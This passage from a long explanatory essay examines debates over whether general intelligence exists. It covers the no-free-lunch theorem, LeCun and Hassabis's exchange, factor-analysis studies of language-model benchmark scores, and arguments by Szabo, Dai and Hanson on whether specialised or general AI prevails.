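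The chess example shows that people reach only a low level at chess, not that their abilities are narrow. A decathlete would lose almost every event to a specialist but is still the better all-round athlete. Chess even counts slightly against LeCun, because people did not evolve to play it, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon. Hassabis made much the same reply, saying it was amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

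The step about blind spots is harder to assess, because we can't give an example of a problem we can't imagine. The paper's example of an ability we lack is echolocation. People can't hunt by echoes as bats do, but zoologists worked out how bats do it and engineers build sonar. If the human mind were a narrow set of tricks, we might expect to often find animals succeeding in ways nobody could explain, and we rarely do. This is some evidence against large blind spots, but it isn't conclusive, since we might fail to notice such successes. LeCun therefore needs another reason to think that there are many unimagined problems. He said on the podcast that there were "lots of mathematical arguments for this", and the paper relies on the best-known one.

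### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the theorem for learning in 1996, and a version for optimisation followed a year later. Imagine a learner that sees the right answers to some questions and has to guess the rest. Now average its score over every possible way the answers could have turned out, counting each way equally. On that average, no method of learning beats any other, and none beats random guessing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the expected share of wrong guesses as

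$$\text{error} = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

where k is the number of possible answers to each question. For yes/no questions, k is 2 and every method is wrong half the time.

For example, three yes-or-no questions, A, B and C, have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers.

| Set | A | B | C | Equal chances | Unequal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
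| 3 | yes | no | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The learner finds out that the answers to A and B are both "yes", which leaves only sets 1 and 2. The answer to C is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. If all eight sets were equally likely to begin with, either guess is right half the time. A learner that says "yes" because it expects patterns to continue will therefore do as well as one that says "no" because it expects them to break. The same is true whatever the answers to A and B are.

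Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a larger example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner sees that 4, 8 and 11 each stay the same, and has to predict what happens to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers. Most people would guess that 0 stays 0, but one of the rules is a cubic formula that turns 0 into 9.

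Experience with earlier problems does not help either, because learning how to learn is itself a learning problem and the theorem applies to it too. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one fixed rule. A number comes up each day, and a creature survives only if its rule leaves that number unchanged. If the original population contained every rule equally often, the creatures that survive days with 4, 8 and 11 do no better than chance on the fourth day.

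LeCun's argument starts from a world where natural selection works, and the theorem's assumption must be false in that world. If the assumption were true, evolution could not have made us good at surviving, because past dangers would have been no guide to new ones. A specialised learner would also do no better on average than a general one.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, and it only works if effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. But a student who learns to read can use that skill in both chemistry and law.

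### Which problems the world contains

In the last column of the table, the two sets in which all the answers agree have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. After two answers of "yes", set 1 is now three times as likely as set 2, so a learner that guesses "yes" for C will be right 75% of the time. When the first two answers differ, it can still do no better than chance, but its average accuracy over all cases is two-thirds instead of a half.

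Lattimore and Hutter point out that not every uneven set of chances has this effect. If A were nearly always "yes" but C were a fair coin toss whatever A and B were, some sets of answers would be much more likely than others, but the learner still couldn't predict C better than chance. To do better, the cases it has seen must carry some information about the cases it hasn't.

In the real world, some patterns are plainly more likely than others. Lattimore and Hutter note that if all possibilities were equally likely, a sky that had been blue for a thousand years would be just as likely to be green tomorrow. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested real data for patterns by trying to compress it. Data with a pattern can be described in a much shorter form, which is impossible for almost all random data. Using trained neural networks,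 they compressed the labels in several standard datasets, including photographs sorted by subject, far more than random labels would allow.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested how much structure different fields share. They arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks learned to make good predictions, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They conclude that one kind of learner can serve many unrelated fields.

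That is good evidence against using the theorem to show that every problem needs its own method, but it doesn't show that one learner is best at everything. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which neural networks' usual preference for simple functions is a handicap, and reports better results when that preference is changed to suit the data. The claim that the world is simple also doesn't fully explain why learning works. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, observe that classical theory has theorems connecting the simplicity of a whole class of models with reliable predictions, but none for the simplicity of a single model, which many recent explanations of deep learning depend on.

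Simplicity also depends on the choice of language, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every learner must start with some bias. Even Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every possible program and favours short ones, can perform much worse than a specialised method that uses background knowledge.

Majumdar sees the theorem as a further reason to insist on a stated collection of tasks. That is fair, but it concedes less to LeCun than it seems to, because the laws of physics have already narrowed the choice of tasks a great deal. The theorem rules out a mind that would do well in every mathematically possible world, but it doesn't establish how much a single mind could do in this one.

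### Hassabis and the Turing machine

Hassabis's main reply was that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter had tried to measure, is the ability to do well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted, from the no free lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and large AI models both met this standard, because they are "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which has unlimited memory and can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

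Goldfeder and colleagues answered that they had not confused the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. They think it is far from obvious that the brain is even roughly a Turing machine. Even if it is, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can deal with only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems.

The sliver is tiny. A ten-by-ten grid of dots, each black or white, can form about 10³⁰ pictures. Writing down the number of ways to sort those pictures into two piles would take more than 10²⁹ digits, and no brain could represent more than a minute fraction of those ways. But nearly all of them have no pattern, so the only way to know which pile a picture belongs in is to look it up. Lattimore and Hutter find such problems no more interesting than predicting coin tosses, and it seems odd to call people narrow for failing at problems that no amount of intelligence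 would help solve.

Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s could carry out any calculation that fit in its memory, and nobody thought it was intelligent. Someone had to type in the program, because the computer could not work out which program a problem needed. Finding that program is the hard part of learning, and LeCun is right that limits on time and memory matter there.

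*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a different argument, that AGI is impossible. It rejects the inference that because brains are physical, a computer can in principle do whatever they do. LeCun can't agree with that thesis, since he wants to build machines that outdo people at everything.

Hassabis's argument is stronger when he talks about what people have done. They get round their limited memory by writing things down, and their limited time by working in groups and leaving the results to their children. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay on an internet forum, denies that individual people are general but accepts that people with computers, or in organisations, come closer. It adds that institutions have blind spots of their own.

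### More general and less general

Another reply that applies to LeCun predates his exchange with Hassabis and was addressed to François Chollet. In 2017, two years before proposing his own measure of intelligence, Chollet wrote that the no-free-lunch theorem proved there was no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

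Yudkowsky asks how one might predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. The narrowest method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. A broader method is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, about two-thirds. On the 73% coin, the rule predicts nearly as well as the specialist within a couple of hundred tosses, and it works just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

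A person is more general still. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while a person sees the pattern and can predict the next toss. Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, would find any pattern that a reasonably short program could produce. Each method can predict roughly the same sequences as the narrower ones, after slightly more tosses, and many others too. On a fair coin, none of them does much worse than guessing.

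So one system can be more general than another even if no system is completely general. Yudkowsky applies this to minds. He argues that people have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't because what people had learned on Earth was still true there. He admits that people would be helpless in a universe where the past was no guide to the future.

This seems to be the best answer to LeCun, because it accepts nearly everything he says about human limits and still gives "general" a use. Its weakness is that each more general coin predictor can do everything the less general ones can, and real minds may not be ordered this way. An octopus controls eight flexible arms, which no person has ever had to do. When each of two systems can do things the other can't, we have to decide how much each task counts before we can say which is more general. Almost any sensible weighting gives the same answer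 for a human and an octopus, but for a human and a language model the answer may depend on the weighting.

Even a clear ranking of systems by intelligence wouldn't show how much more intelligent one is than another. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the prediction that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls doubts about the concept of general intelligence "well taken" but grants the concept for the sake of argument, and instead questions claims about how much intelligence has grown. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks what "intelligent" could mean here, and why intelligence in that sense should bring the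 enormous powers that people predict. He notes that in chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in playing strength.

Yudkowsky's ranking allows us to say that a language model is more general than Deep Blue, but not that the generality of AI doubled last year. The scratch test geologists use for minerals has the same limit, since it ranks diamond above quartz without measuring how many times harder diamond is. Plotting general intelligence on a graph and extending the line requires a unit as well as a ranking. Thorstad suggests Chollet's learning efficiency as one candidate.

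### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call such a system general and don't want to measure it against human performance.

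They hope to reach it through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of raw data without human labels, and through world models, which let a system simulate the results of an action before taking it. They doubt that any single architecture will be enough.

Suppose a machine that fits this definition spends a week with a firm's accounts and becomes better than the accountant, then spends another week on the firm's contracts and becomes better than the lawyer. This machine is an AGI by the usual rough definition. SAI is the harder standard, because it covers any task rather than most, includes physical tasks, and requires the machine to do better than people rather than match them. It would be strange to deny that a machine which could learn every human job was general, unless "general" is defined so that nothing could be.

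"Intelligence" in the proposal could instead refer to a collection of systems, with a separate specialist for each task. Parts of the paper support this reading, including its recommendation to build the strongest possible specialists and combine them where necessary, and its slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. SAI would then be a real alternative to a single general system. But something has to produce a new specialist whenever a new task comes up. If engineers do it, much of the adaptability is theirs, whereas a program that does it without their help is itself a general learner, however narrow the specialists it produces.

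LeCun seems to want more breadth than the slogan suggests. In a discussion that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences published in 2026, he said the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", but spoke of a hope for more generic models that could make a wider range of predictions.

SAI also has trouble meeting the standards that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to other definitions. They criticise OpenAI's definition for its ever-growing list of tasks, but their own covers every human task and every useful task beyond those, and they leave "utility" undefined. Measuring how fast a system adapts doesn't remove the problem. If one system learns chess in an hour and Polish in a month, and another does the reverse, which one adapts faster depends on how much chess matters relative to Polish.

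The proposal still has two merits. It counts abilities that people lack, such as spotting patterns in data with thousands of variables, which a definition based on what educated adults can do leaves out. Those abilities may be among the most valuable things a machine could offer. The proposal also emphasises learning, as Chollet did. Researchers could accept both points and still keep the word "general".

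### What is verbal and what is factual

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general", and no experiment could settle that part. Both agree that finite systems have to specialise to some extent and that people can adapt to a remarkable range of tasks. Hassabis calls that range general because it is so wide, while LeCun refuses to because it is such a small part of what is mathematically possible.

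Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, a month after their exchange, LeCun and Hassabis agreed that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI. Later in 2026, according to The Decoder, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun did not consider current AI intelligent at all, because he uses the word only for solving new problems without prior training. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called those models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

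LeCun's forecast is separate from his objection to the word. On the December podcast he called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". That forecast can't follow from the claim that no intelligence is general, which would be just as true after a machine had learned every human job. It rests on his belief that language models can't learn enough about the physical world from text, a belief that can be tested on machines.

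The other factual question is whether learning one task helps or hinders a system with the next. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that unrelated tasks will often interfere with each other, so that a system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry will do worse than a specialist at either. But they make an exception for systems that develop specialised internal parts, which makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could credit any single model's success to specialists within it. A company that could buy one such model to do all its work would have little reason to care whether it contained specialists.

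## Whether the abilities of AI models rise together or separately

A new language model usually beats its predecessor at law questions, coding and algebra alike. Its abilities seem more closely related than they would be if "AGI" were only a name for a collection of unrelated tools. In that case, how well a system did one task would be little guide to how well it did another, just as a program's strength at chess doesn't show whether it can translate Polish. Researchers have measured how far language models' abilities rise together, using methods that psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

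### How to look for a general factor

The data table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The correlation between two columns is 1 if their scores rise in perfect step from model to model, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests nearly all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. He proposed that a single underlying quantity, g, explained it.

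To find out how much one number can account for, researchers often calculate the first principal component. This is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total 10. Since the tests are all alike, the best weights are equal, and the variance of the weighted sum comes to 1 for a test itself plus 0.7 for each of the nine others. The first component's share is therefore

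$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.7}{10} = 73\%$$

The other nine components share the remaining 27%. If the ten tests were unrelated, the first component would have only 10%, plus any increase due to chance.

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it sets aside the variation peculiar to each test and tries to explain only what the tests share. Its percentages are therefore not strictly comparable with those from principal components. With either method, researchers can run the same calculation on a table of random numbers of the same shape, then keep only the dimensions that are larger than chance would produce.

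### One large dimension

Burnell and colleagues ran the first study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). According to Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The largest factor explained only 33% of the variation that the tests shared, which suggests separate abilities. But the comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, and the tasks correlated with one another at 0.56 on average, which suggests that the abilities tend to rise together. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small number of models.

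Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They then tried to sort the tests into the broad abilities that psychologists recognise in people, using the same theory that Hendrycks used for his ten-ability test, but could not get an acceptable fit. The results did fit a general factor on which every test depended heavily, plus a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had found "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because they saw little sign of an ability to reason about new problems.

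Studies of newer models have also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to scores published by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the check against random numbers supported a single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the firm's July 2026 leaderboard.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the largest dimension |
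|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Some of Zhu's 96 models are the same model at different settings. The average correlation between Zhu's twelve tests was 0.79. With that value, the formula above gives 81%, close to the 79% in the table.

Four of Zhu's tests imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, and companies consult such tests when deciding what to buy. These four did not form a separate factor. A plain average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in them, and using three factors raised this only to 81%. That small gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

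Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has used this regularity to rate models on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a version of this scale, the Capabilities Index, that combined 39 benchmarks. Each model gets one number, and a curve for each benchmark converts that number into an expected score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the method, notes that one number leaves something out, because one model may beat another at coding but do worse at interpreting images. Even so, Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, although some correlation is inevitable because the index is made from them.

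When Epoch AI ran a component analysis on the same data, the first component captured only about half the variation. Models scored high on a second component, of borderline statistical significance, if they were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores on it.

### What fell in the rise and fall of G

The fall in Krakauer's title refers to the share of variation in models' scores that the first component explains, not to their ability. Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and doctoral-level science. The first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023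 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months.

Krakauer thinks every ability rose together in the first period because the laboratories were all training larger models on more data. The laboratories then diverged, some towards long chains of reasoning and others towards coding or the use of tools. Models kept improving throughout, but a single number came to describe them less completely. Krakauer also reports a steeper fall, to 64% on four tests, but that figure comes from only four models.

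Seven models is also a small sample. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on five tests to destroy any real relationship, the first component still reached about 58% one time in twenty. Both 92% and 77% are well above that, so each period had a general factor, but the difference between them could well be due to chance. The fall may also have happened because the leading models were approaching full marks on some of the older tests. The small differences that remain near the top of a scale are largely noise, which lowers correlations. Zhu's 79% in July 2026 gives no sign that the fall continued, though the tests were different and the models came from a longer period.

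Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he subtracted it from the scores, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that progress on one ability comes with losses in another. Most of this pattern results from the subtraction itself. His five tests have almost equal weight in the general factor, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, the remaining scores will correlate at around −0.25 on average whether or not there is any trade-off.

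Competition mathematics still correlated with doctoral-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). This suggests two smaller groups of abilities beneath the general ability, much as psychologists find in people.

### Whether size and age explain the factor

A large model usually beats a small one at everything, and a new model usually beats an old one, so the general factor might be an indirect measure of how big or how recent a model is.

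Kearns tested how much model size accounts for the correlation between scores on different tasks. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as they change hands. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. Kearns then predicted every score from the model's number of parameters, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so models that are good for their size at one task still tend to be good for their size at others.

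Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one factor with 72% of the shared variation, while Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, gave two large factors with 41% and 36%. But the preferred model also rescaled the scores, stretching out differences near the top and bottom of each test. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and including size added little.

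It is also unclear how much the objection would prove if it were right. When a year of training makes someone faster at running, rowing and cycling, we still think fitness is real. If making a model larger improves its law, algebra and Polish together, that is roughly what a believer in general ability would predict. A sceptic can reply that developers also train larger models on more text of every kind, so each skill may be improving separately, from its own share of the text.

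Age has a clearer effect. One of the tests on Epoch AI's site has results for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would score the newer of those two higher. When Krakauer removed the upward trend over time from the scores of all 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar correction, and the main factor's share of the shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on that drop includes no change. Progress over time probably accounts for some of the general factor, but most of it remains after these corrections.

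### Similar tests and similar systems

Correlations also depend on which tests researchers choose. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applied component analysis to ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the first component explained 95% of the variation. That component is not a measure of general intelligence, since all 23 tasks belong to one profession.

The tests in the broader studies are more varied than that. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. The gap is small, so similarity of subject can't be the main reason that scores agree. But tests on different subjects may still be alike in form. Most consist of typed questions or programming problems with answers that are easy to mark. Epoch AI's component analysis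 went further afield, with tests of video, factory-building games and the operation of a computer, and this may be why its first component was so much smaller. (Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores, which could have affected the result in either direction.)

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten AI models. A model's combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks. Scores on one part, a set of picture puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern, had almost no correlation with that average, at 0.09. Neither figure is precise, because the sample was so small.

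Small samples also inflate the first component, as Krakauer's shuffled scores show, so there is good reason to distrust results from seven or ten models. The problem has little effect on the larger studies. With 96 models and twelve tests, random numbers rarely give a first component above 15% of the variance, and Zhu found 79%.

A more basic limit is that these samples contain only general-purpose models. AlphaFold cannot take a law exam, and Deep Blue can only play chess. If researchers added a few hundred such systems and scored them zero on every task they cannot attempt, the correlations would drop sharply. The studies show that abilities are correlated in general-purpose models, but not that they must be correlated in every kind of machine. The figures in the table are therefore consistent with the prediction that specialised tools will win the market.

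### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all.

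The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' spending may be better evidence. Developers invest heavily in training material for particular industries, which would be strange if improvement in one field carried over freely to the rest. Even this is not decisive, because training on one industry may help with others.

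A direct test would be to give models a task unlike anything in their training data and see whether those with the most general ability do best. Developers keep that data secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which tasks qualify. People also tend to publicise new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would bias the sample of tasks.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each mental test draws on a large number of small abilities. Any two tests share some of these, so all the scores would correlate even if nobody had a general ability. A later theory holds that separate abilities help one another grow during childhood. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the general factor, a well-established statistic that summarises what people's test scores have in common, from the claim that a single thing in the mind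 causes it.

The cause may well be different in machines than in people. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes they have found empty. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version when it showed the boxes as a picture. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble in the same places as the eleven human volunteers.

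This affects how much we can infer from a single result. People's general intelligence scores predict their performance at work fairly well, because someone who can pass a hard exam can usually do many other things it didn't test. We can't assume this of a model that gets the same result.

### Uneven ability

A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven ability. Suppose three models score 90, 92 and 95 on a law exam, and 10, 12 and 15 at reading the time from a picture of a clock. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even though all three models are bad at telling the time. The factor describes how models differ from one another, not how much a single model's ability varies between tasks. A task that every model fails has no effect on the factor, because the models' scores on it don't differ.

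In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for weaknesses of this kind. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong, and gave them to 18 models. The best five scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. Many benchmarks count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter standard, giving credit only when a model was right every time, on repeated runs and on close variants of the same question. The best five averaged 86% by that standard. Mistakes in interpreting images made up 73% of the wrong answers.

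Because the questions were based on earlier failures, 86% probably understates how reliable these models are at easy tasks in general. But even rare mistakes add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices an error, will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time. An employer who wants to leave the agent unsupervised will care more about how often it finishes without a mistake than about its best performance.

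In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think such results should be expected. They reject the common view that AI progresses along a line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they tie general intelligence to achieving many goals in many environments, but they see no correct way to weight those goals and environments, so they deny that a single scale could rank all systems. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, without ever going through a humanlike stage.

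They conclude that enthusiasts can't infer from a machine's high score on an IQ test that it has the other abilities we would expect in a person with that score. Nor can sceptics infer that a machine lacks general intelligence from a ridiculous mistake alone, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and those mistakes might look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't make them.

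The factor studies weaken this argument somewhat. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the more weakly abilities correlate, the more information is lost by reducing intelligence to one scale. They cite Howard Gardner, who held that human abilities are largely separate, but psychologists have repeatedly found positive correlations between mental tests. The correlations are even stronger among language models. A single number loses some information, as Epoch AI found, but it works well for comparing language models.

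Their argument is much stronger for comparisons between a model and a person. An ordinary adult would do very well on Humanity's First Exam and score almost zero on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which Astra has nearly mastered. No position on a scale fitted to language models would predict both results. A forecaster can extend the scale to estimate how far next year's models will be ahead of this year's, but needs another way to judge when models will match people.

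## Why specialised tools were expected to come first and win

The studies of benchmark scores leave open whether a customer would do better with a tool made for the job, and many people who thought about AI expected the tool to win. Nick Szabo, known for his early work on digital money, gave one of the fullest arguments for this view in 2011. He was attacking the idea of the singularity, a time when self-improving machines would suddenly transform the world.

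### The division of labour

Szabo began by observing that engineers had been putting pieces of human intelligence into machines for centuries: arithmetic in mechanical calculators, logic in vacuum tubes, accounting and linear algebra on the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s, then typesetting. Each had its own period of explosive growth, but intelligence in general never did. In 1900, skill at mental arithmetic was one of the main signs of a clever person. By 2011, machines did quadrillions of sums for every one that a person did in their head, and few people saw this as a problem.

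He expected software to keep specialising because modern economies depend on extreme specialisation. Even if someone built a general intelligence, he wrote, specialised machines would "soundly beat it in the marketplace". He imagined quadrillions of kinds of program, each brilliant at one thing and hopeless at everything else. People would gradually lose their jobs to these programs, until the only jobs left were those where customers want a human, such as in sport and nail salons.

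He went further in *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that an AGI, whenever someone built one, would be "extremely inferior to then-existing algorithms for any particular task", including the tasks of learning and of choosing algorithms.

The economic argument is weaker than it looks. Adam Smith, who made the division of labour famous, thought that a philosopher and a street porter differed mainly because of habit, custom and education rather than inborn ability. People gain from specialising largely because life is short, and years spent learning law can't be spent learning surgery. A program can keep both skills, and its owner can divide labour among a thousand identical copies of one general system, with some drafting contracts and others reading scans.

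Szabo's history also includes only tasks that engineers had already automated. Arithmetic and typesetting follow rules that someone can write down. Nobody in 2011 could write down the rules for being a good secretary, so the list was poor evidence about how machines would eventually learn to do that job.

### Tools that nobody has invented

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who, like Szabo, had designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, made the best reply in the LessWrong thread. He asked why people exist if specialised intelligence always wins. Evolution had plenty of time to fill every niche with an animal that had the right narrow skills, yet people now occupy a great many of those niches. Dai explained that a specialised algorithm may be more efficient where one exists, but often none does, because inventing one is hard for both engineers and evolution.

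Much office work is like this. A manager might spend a morning calming an angry supplier, working out why an invoice is wrong and finding a room for forty people at an hour's notice. A programmer could perhaps write a tool for each problem, but by the time it was ready the manager would have a different problem.

Dai also argued that a general AI could use any existing specialised algorithm and invent others as needed. Szabo answered that choosing algorithms is itself a specialised skill, and that a program good at it in one field may be bad at it in another. He thought markets would pick the best of these programs for each field. This is plausible for established fields with many competing products, but it doesn't explain who works out what to do when a new kind of problem comes up. At present, that is usually a person. Szabo accepted that people are much more general than their tools, though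 he thought of a person as a collection of special-purpose ways of learning. A machine with a similar collection would be an AGI by the usual rough definition.

They also disagreed about timing. Szabo expected specialised programs to have taken nearly all jobs before anyone built an AGI. Dai suggested that an AGI might come while people still did many jobs, because nobody had found the algorithms to do those jobs. His example was a computer simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann running at ten times human speed. Szabo replied that the evidence for his own view was much better than the evidence that AGI was important, but that he was not highly confident in his view.

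### The cost of a general search

Szabo's second argument came from computer science. Marcus Hutter, who devised the measure of universal intelligence with Shane Legg, had also described an ideal agent called AIXI, which uses Solomonoff induction to decide what to do. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter designed a version with a time limit, but Szabo pointed out that its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the environment it analyses. Most practical algorithms are far faster. For an environment with n parts, where n is 50, a method that takes n² steps needs 2,500, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.1 quadrillion, and each additional part doubles that second number.

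Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point about planning. Finding a plan that works in an arbitrary environment quickly becomes intractable in the worst case. A specialised agent can avoid the worst case because its designers have limited the environments and goals it must handle. They grant that worst-case intractability doesn't make planning impossible in practice.

Both arguments, like the no-free-lunch theorem, count only against a machine that could handle any environment. People plan holidays and run factories without solving the worst case, and a machine could do the same.

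Szabo also doubted general learners because he thought machines could learn about the world only where engineers had an accurate simulation of it. By his count, John Koza's roughly 20 years of evolving programs automatically had produced about 20 useful inventions, mostly in electronics, where simulation is easy. Szabo considered nearly all the human knowledge in a source such as Wikipedia almost meaningless to a computer. Large language models have since learned an enormous amount from that kind of text, so he was wrong about one of his main reasons for expecting general learning to go slowly.

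### Many small parts

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion by asking what intelligence is made of. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by a group that studies the future of AI, he said that most of the value in schools, companies and nations lies in many specific tools, with relatively little in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most progress must come from small improvements.

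Hanson offered some evidence that innovation works this way. The most-cited academic papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field, even mathematics, which people think of as a subject of a few powerful ideas. The performance of the best locomotives also rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He expected AI to progress in the same way, which was partly why he thought human-level AI was at least a century off.

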